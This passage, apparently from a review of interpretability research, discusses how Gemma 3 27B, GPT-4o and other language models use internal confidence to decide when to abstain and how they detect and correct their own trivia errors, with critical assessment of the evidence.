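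The third phase changed confidence directly by steering the activations of Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the questions. The steering pattern was the average difference in activations between cases where Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining and cases where the two probabilities were closer. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. Subtracting the pattern at full strength raised this to 66.5%, and adding it lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% with the pattern subtracted and 53.7% with it added, as one would expect if Gemma was answering more questions it was unsure about.

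This shows that the activations influence the decision, but it is less clear that they represent confidence. The researchers built the pattern from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it could instead represent a readiness to answer. They calculate that 67.1% of the effect came from shifting probability from abstaining to the other options. But the model always picked the most probable option in this experiment, so it abstained whenever abstaining (option five) had the highest probability. The measure of "confidence" in this calculation is therefore very close to the decision it is meant to explain.

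In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. A model that followed this exactly, with token probability as its confidence, would be undecided when the threshold equalled that probability. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated the threshold at which it was undecided as

$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

where *C* is its token probability from the first phase, in percent. With a *C* of 80, the result is about 46, so GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, even though its confidence was far above that. At a *C* of 90 the figure is about 64. GPT-4o responded to both the threshold and its confidence, but was much more cautious than the instruction required. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording. Of 20 paraphrases, 13 made it abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%,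 and the researchers used the one with the highest rate.

The most surprising result is that the confidence the models stated in words helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability. In the table, the first two columns show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). The last two show how well statistical models predicted abstention in the second phase, on a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate. Both statistical models also included the question's difficulty and subject matter.

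| Model | Correctness: stated confidence | Correctness: token probability | Abstention: token probability | Abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence predicted well whether the model would give an answer or abstain, but it predicted poorly whether the answer was correct. It correlated only moderately with token probability, at 0.32 to 0.43 across the four models. The researchers also tried to predict correctness from Gemma's activations. The part of this prediction that stated confidence and token probability did not account for predicted abstention only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51). They conclude that Gemma's decisions do not draw on privileged access to whether its answers are correct.

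In this study, a model "uses confidence" if an internal state that varies from question to question influences whether it answers, and instructions can change how high that state must be for it to answer. Evidence that models use confidence in this sense counts against the idea that confidence figures are only words, unconnected to what a model does. It also meets part of the requirement that knowledge should guide action. But a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the state is an evaluation of the answer. The researchers say that their results are consistent with a separate evaluation process but don't rule out other explanations.

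### Finding and fixing errors

A model can abstain based on a general sense of doubt, but to correct an error it needs a better answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question and rated its confidence. It was then shown its answer again without outside feedback, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

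Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, so unaided revision can work. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors but put few right answers at risk by revising. It changed 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. These corrections account for roughly the whole gain, so Gemma can have spoiled very few right answers. GPT-3.5 failed in the earlier tests because it changed right answers too readily.

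Planted wrong answers were easier to detect than Gemma's own errors, which were answers it had already assigned a high probability. The researchers measured detection with *d*′, which is 0 if a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and rises as the model distinguishes them better. This measure was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from elsewhere and 5.08 for unrelated ones.

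Kumaran and colleagues argue that token probabilities can't explain how Gemma detects errors. Gemma always picked the most probable token, so they reason that a system relying on those probabilities could never flag its chosen answer as wrong. This is too strong, because an answer with a probability of 0.30 can be more probable than every alternative and still probably be wrong, and a system could flag it for that reason.

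The data are more convincing than this argument. Token probability did not predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would flag (AUROC 0.481), but stated confidence did (0.737). Activations at the line break after the answer, where the earlier experiments had found a source of Gemma's stated confidence, predicted flagging much better (0.958).

Intervening on the network showed that this information can affect the verdict. When the researchers removed the answer's content from the prompt, *d*′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activations at the line break in one layer recovered about 74% of the loss. Disrupting the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

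However, predicting which answers Gemma will flag is different from predicting which ones are wrong. Gemma gave its stated confidence and its later verdict in response to similar questions about the same answer, so the two should agree to some extent even if neither is accurate. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probability did so with 0.76. An outside program might therefore have chosen which answers to retry about as well as Gemma did, by picking those with the lowest token probability.

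The researchers also claim that the activations show whether Gemma has the knowledge to fix an error. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its stated confidence barely predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.524). The activations were only slightly better predictors (0.614), though the result was stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774). The evidence that activations predict successful correction is therefore weaker than the evidence that they predict doubt.

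Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the same signal to decide when to recheck a step. They did not test this, because their experiments involved short answers without written reasoning. If they are right, models should mostly recheck steps that the signal marks as doubtful, and researchers would have to explain why so many rechecks find nothing to correct.
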